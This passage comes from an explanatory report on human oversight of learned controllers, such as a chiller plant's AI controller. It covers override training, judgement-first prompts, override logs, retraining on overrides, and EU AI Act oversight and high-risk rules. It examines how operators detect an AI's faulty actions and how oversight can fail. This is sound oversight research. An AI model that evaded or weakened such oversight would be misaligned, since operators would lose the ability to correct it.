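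Pairing each failure with a sound action that looks almost the same should reduce this risk. The trainer could show the 21 °C order on a dry day and on the day the sensor stuck, then ask operators which one to override and how they can tell. Operators who override both have become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. The training takes operators away from the plant, and engineers have to update it when retraining the controller removes old weaknesses or creates new ones.

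### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who see the controller's proposal first may look only for reasons to accept it. With a judgement-first prompt, operators give their own assessment before seeing the proposal.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated criminal cases. In the first, 150 people judged three defendants from witness statements. An invented AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly, but its third assessment contradicted the witnesses. Some participants judged each case before seeing the assessment, while others had to confirm or modify the assessment before judging the case. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessments before judging.

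Agudo and colleagues describe similar results from other studies. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing an AI system's wrong suggestion did better and followed it less often, though they still sometimes followed it. In a study by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's.

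People who commit to a decision before seeing a system's advice can still miss its errors. Festor and colleagues had intensive-care doctors choose a dose first, and the doctors still let through about one in six unsafe recommendations.

The prompt takes too long for every five-minute step, so a plant could reserve it for large departures from the usual settings. It could also make operators more attached to their habits, since someone who has just typed 24 °C may see the controller's 21 °C as a mistake to correct. It may be better to ask for a fact that helps them judge the order, such as "How cold can the towers get the water this afternoon?" An operator who answers 25 °C will see that the towers can't reach the 21 °C ordered, while one who answers 19 °C on a dry day has no reason to reject the order.

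### The override log

The remedy for an override depends on its cause, which the plant's ordinary records rarely show. An override log should record the controller's action, what the operator replaced it with, the reason, and what happened afterwards. A short menu of reasons with room for a comment keeps the extra work small. Operators must also be able to give the real reason without fear of blame, because those who expect blame will choose the most defensible reason on the menu.

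Engineers can sort an entry in three steps:

1. Correct any wrong or missing facts and run the controller again. If its action changes, the controller lacked information.
2. If the action stays the same, compare the controller's predictions with the measurements. If they were clearly wrong, the controller is at fault.
3. If the predictions were right, show them to the operator. An operator who would now accept the action had lacked information. One who still objects disagrees about the goals.

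Here is an invented week at the chiller plant:

| Entry | Controller's action | Operator's replacement | Reason given | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water at 21 °C | 25 °C | "Muggy outside, but the sensor says dry" | Sensor found stuck; fan power fell |
| 2 | Water at 21 °C | 24 °C | "Fans working too hard" | Total power rose by 30 kW, on a dry day |
| 3 | Start pump 3 | Leave it off | "Fourth start today" | Slightly higher energy use, as predicted |
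| 4 | Water at 21 °C | 24 °C | "Chiller power isn't dropping" | Total power fell by 10 kW |
| 5 | All settings | Rule sequence | None | Rules ran the plant for 12 hours |

In entry 1, the controller orders warmer water when engineers enter the true wet-bulb temperature, so it had lacked that information. The plant should repair the sensor and compare its readings with a weather report from then on.

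In entry 2, the controller correctly predicted a net saving. The operator noticed the increase at the fans but not the larger saving at the chillers, and accepted the order after seeing both figures. The display should show the net saving beside the setpoint, and the controller should stay as it is.

Entry 3 is a disagreement over goals. The controller correctly predicted the energy saving, but the operator cares more about wear on the pump. The plant manager has to decide how much energy saving justifies a pump start, then have the engineers change the reward or tell operators why it will stay the same.

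Entry 4 looks like entry 2 except for its outcome. The sensors were right, but dirt in the chillers had removed most of the expected saving, and the controller hadn't learned this. Engineers should limit the controller to warmer water until they clean the chillers or retrain it on recent data.

Nobody can classify entry 5 without asking the operator. If the operator explains that the night shift was never trained on the controller, then the operator lacked information, and the remedy is to train the night shift and agree on who switches the controller back on.

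Only entry 4 might call for retraining. A manager who counted overrides would have seen five signs of distrust, three of them about the same setpoint.

The log covers only the actions that operators stopped. To find missed overrides, engineers also need to review a random sample of the actions that operators allowed.

### Retraining on overrides

Designers could use the log of overrides to train the controller. Retzlaff and colleagues list demonstrations and advice on actions among the ways people can guide reinforcement learning, and an override seems to be both. Woods and colleagues also propose using people's interactions with a controller to improve its decisions and explanations.

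The simplest method trains the controller to copy the operator's replacement action in each logged situation. The controller would learn operators' mistakes along with their knowledge. In the earlier comparison of three displays, operators with the best display made 135 overrides; 40 stopped a harmful action and 95 replaced a sound one. A controller that copied them all would learn more than twice as many bad corrections as good ones. If it also treated every accepted action as correct, it would learn to repeat the ten harmful actions that operators missed.

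Copying also fails when the operator's knowledge isn't among the controller's inputs. In entry 1, the operator chose 25 °C while the sensor read 15 °C. On a genuinely dry day the sensor gives the same reading, but 21 °C is the right choice. If the controller trained equally on both cases, it would settle on about 23 °C, which is wrong on both days. It needs a second source of weather data before it can learn anything from this override.

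A controller that copies its operators will also receive fewer overrides, whether or not it has improved. Engineers should therefore test each retrained version on planted faults and on energy use.

It is safer to learn from what happened after an override without assuming that the operator was right. If engineers retrain prediction networks like those in Luo and colleagues' controller on entry 2, the networks learn that 24 °C used 30 kW more on a dry day. From entry 4, they learn that 24 °C used 10 kW less when the chillers were dirty. The networks need a measurement that reveals the dirt to tell these cases apart. With that measurement, the controller can keep its order on the dry day and change it when the chillers are dirty.

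Operators should hear when an override leads to a change in the controller. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. If operators read that last week's override led to a new limit on the water temperature, they have evidence that this controller can be corrected and a reason to fill in the log next time.

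## What do laws and technical rules assume about the operator?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give the people who oversee a high-risk AI system the means to understand, override and stop it. This duty doesn't cover many learned controllers, because a system that only saves energy usually isn't high-risk. Where the duty applies, it lets operators intervene but sets no standard for how often their decisions must be correct.

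### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. It defines "operator" as a provider, deployer, importer or similar business, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. This can confuse people who work in control rooms, where the operator is the person at the screen. The Act describes that person as someone "to whom human oversight is assigned".

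Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system's output interpretable for deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to give the job of oversight to competent people. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has more detail on what those people must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
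- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

None of this requires a particular kind of explanation. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could reasonably argue that showing an operator which water temperatures the cooling towers can reach is more helpful than listing the sensor readings that influenced the controller.

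### When a controller counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The other covers uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

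The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

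A chiller controller that only lowers electricity use is therefore probably not a safety component if independent protections keep the equipment and the building safe when it fails. A learned controller for a town's heating network might be one if a fault could leave homes without heat in a hard frost and no fallback controller would take over. The provider chooses the intended purpose, but calling the system an optimiser doesn't exempt it if its failure would be dangerous.

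The new definition mentions property, but the exception that brings dangerous optimisers back into scope mentions only health and safety. It's therefore unclear whether a data-centre cooling controller that could ruin servers without hurting anyone is in scope.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
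| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing how traffic is managed |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance when separate safety systems keep working |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand when other systems handle safety |

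None of the examples is a learned controller for cooling or heating. The traffic lights come closest, since that system acts directly on equipment.

Some of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission treats detecting anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when the anomalies go to a human operator to check, in order to enrich decision-making. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to potential harm isn't direct, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. The July exception for dangerous optimisers doesn't contain the word "direct", so a provider would be taking a risk by relying on the forecasting example.

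McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that the deployer must also be a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that a government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one heating company and not at another, although operators at both would face the same faults. Deployers don't have to tell providers of this status. They can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents, so a provider may learn only from a customer's tender that the oversight duties apply.

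Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy, applies even to controllers that aren't high-risk. Before July 2026, it required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. For many energy-saving controllers, this may be the Act's only requirement concerning the operator's competence.

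### Application dates

The oversight duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, at least for Annex III uses. The European Union postponed them but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26.

| System | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in infrastructure listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
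| High-risk system already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities, already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. That condition is harder to apply to a learned controller. Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller networks every day, which changed the controller's behaviour but not the method that produced it. A court would have to decide whether "design" means the method or the resulting policy.

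Companies also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Standards on oversight could therefore determine whether a provider has to test operators with planted faults or can just document a stop button and a training course.

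### Machinery, aviation and operational technology

For machinery, the European Union moved the requirements out of the AI Act and into the sector's own law. By 2 August 2028, machinery rules must reflect the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over. A manufacturer will have to build a machine that people can oversee, but the AI Act won't require the factory to have a competent person oversee it, though workplace safety law may.

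The Act also treats aviation separately. Annex III covers road traffic but not air traffic. Under a provision in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this to more parts of aviation law. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", and lawmakers wanted to avoid interfering with the sector's existing certification system. For an air traffic adviser like the one in MAHALO, the practical duties would therefore depend on how aviation rules adapt Article 14 for someone who has seconds to respond.

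In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other American agencies and partners from six countries, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. The guidance names two risks that owners of critical infrastructure must manage: process models that drift over time, and bypasses of safety processes.

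Drift, such as the slow build-up of dirt in the chillers described earlier, is hard for an operator to detect from a single action. Detecting it takes weeks or months of meter readings, so it is more a job for the organisation than for the operator on shift.

### Interpretable output and sound overrides

Articles 13 and 14 treat interpretation as a step towards effective oversight. Interpretation can help, but an operator may interpret an action correctly and still misjudge it, for example when the controller acted on a reading from a stuck sensor.

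Article 14's duty to help people detect anomalies is closer to what an operator needs, but it doesn't require providers to show how many harmful actions operators detect. A provider could supply a clear, faithful explanation display that leaves operators no better at telling harmful actions from sound ones, and it would be hard to prove that the display broke the law. The test with faulty outputs that Langer and colleagues proposed would provide evidence of how many harmful actions operators detect.

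Article 14 includes a warning about over-reliance but none about needless overrides, which fits its purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights rather than energy savings. A warning about automation bias might just make operators more suspicious, so that they catch more of the controller's harmful actions but also override more of its sound ones. That may be a good trade for a safety component, if the overrides are themselves safe.

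A duty to keep someone "aware" is also difficult to enforce, as the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out. It criticises the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many screens one person watches on a night shift.

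### The power to override

A stop button is useful only if something safe happens afterwards. In a chiller plant, the operator can switch back to the rule sequence that ran the plant before the learned controller. An air traffic controller who switches off a learned adviser must still understand the traffic well enough to separate converging aircraft. Reaching the law's "safe state" therefore depends partly on the operator's skill, which the professionals in the TAPAS trials worried would erode over years of monitoring.

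*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems earn more trust, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. It also argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges such problems nor seriously addresses them. The current text does name automation bias, but the criticism that it doesn't seriously address the problem is more convincing. The Act requires companies to make people aware of the bias without specifying how to keep someone alert for a failure that may happen once a year.

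Even so, imperfect oversight can be worth having. Article 14 presents human oversight as a safeguard especially for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Suppose a controller issues 100 harmful orders a year and automatic limits block 90 of them. An operator who catches half of the remaining ten prevents five more. Operators can also catch faults that no automatic limit would, because they may know, for example, that it is humid outside or that a technician is working on a pump.

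That benefit disappears if designers relax the limits because there is an operator. If the limits blocked only 80 orders, the operator would catch ten of the remaining 20. The other ten would get through, as many as with the stricter limits and no operator.

Another reason to require a person with the power to override is that, if a heating controller leaves a block of flats cold, the residents can call someone who can change its decision that evening. If the plant stores interpretable output, investigators can also use it to see whether the controller acted on a false reading or misjudged a correct one. A duty to tell people what a system does and where it fails would have addressed one of the clearest failures in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the omission of the MCAS software from the flight manual.

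### Responsibility for a missed override

Articles 13, 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual operator. After an accident, though, a company can point out that a trained person was on shift, had an explanation on the screen and didn't press the button. The documents that prove compliance then become evidence against the operator, who may already be inclined to override the controller's good actions for fear of blame.

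A single missed override is weak evidence of carelessness. Take an operator who catches 80% of harmful actions, the rate with the best of the three displays compared earlier. If ten harmful actions occur in a year, and the operator's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Nearly every operator this good would miss something within the year, so a company that punishes whoever is on shift at the time is mostly punishing them for bad luck.

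To judge the operator fairly, an investigator would have to establish whether the operator could have known the action was harmful, had time to check it, had a safer alternative, and could have intervened without being penalised for lost production. Even an operator the deployer judged competent can't read the reasons for every setting the chiller controller issues before the next ones arrive, despite being nominally responsible for them all.

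The argument against assigning operators impossible tasks is compatible with human oversight. An operator who disabled an alarm, or ignored a clear warning with plenty of time to act, should still be held responsible. A deployer can divide responsibility more fairly by writing down in advance which actions it expects the operator to check and how long each check should take. The deployer would then be responsible for all other actions, and would have to protect against them with automatic limits and regular tests of the controller.
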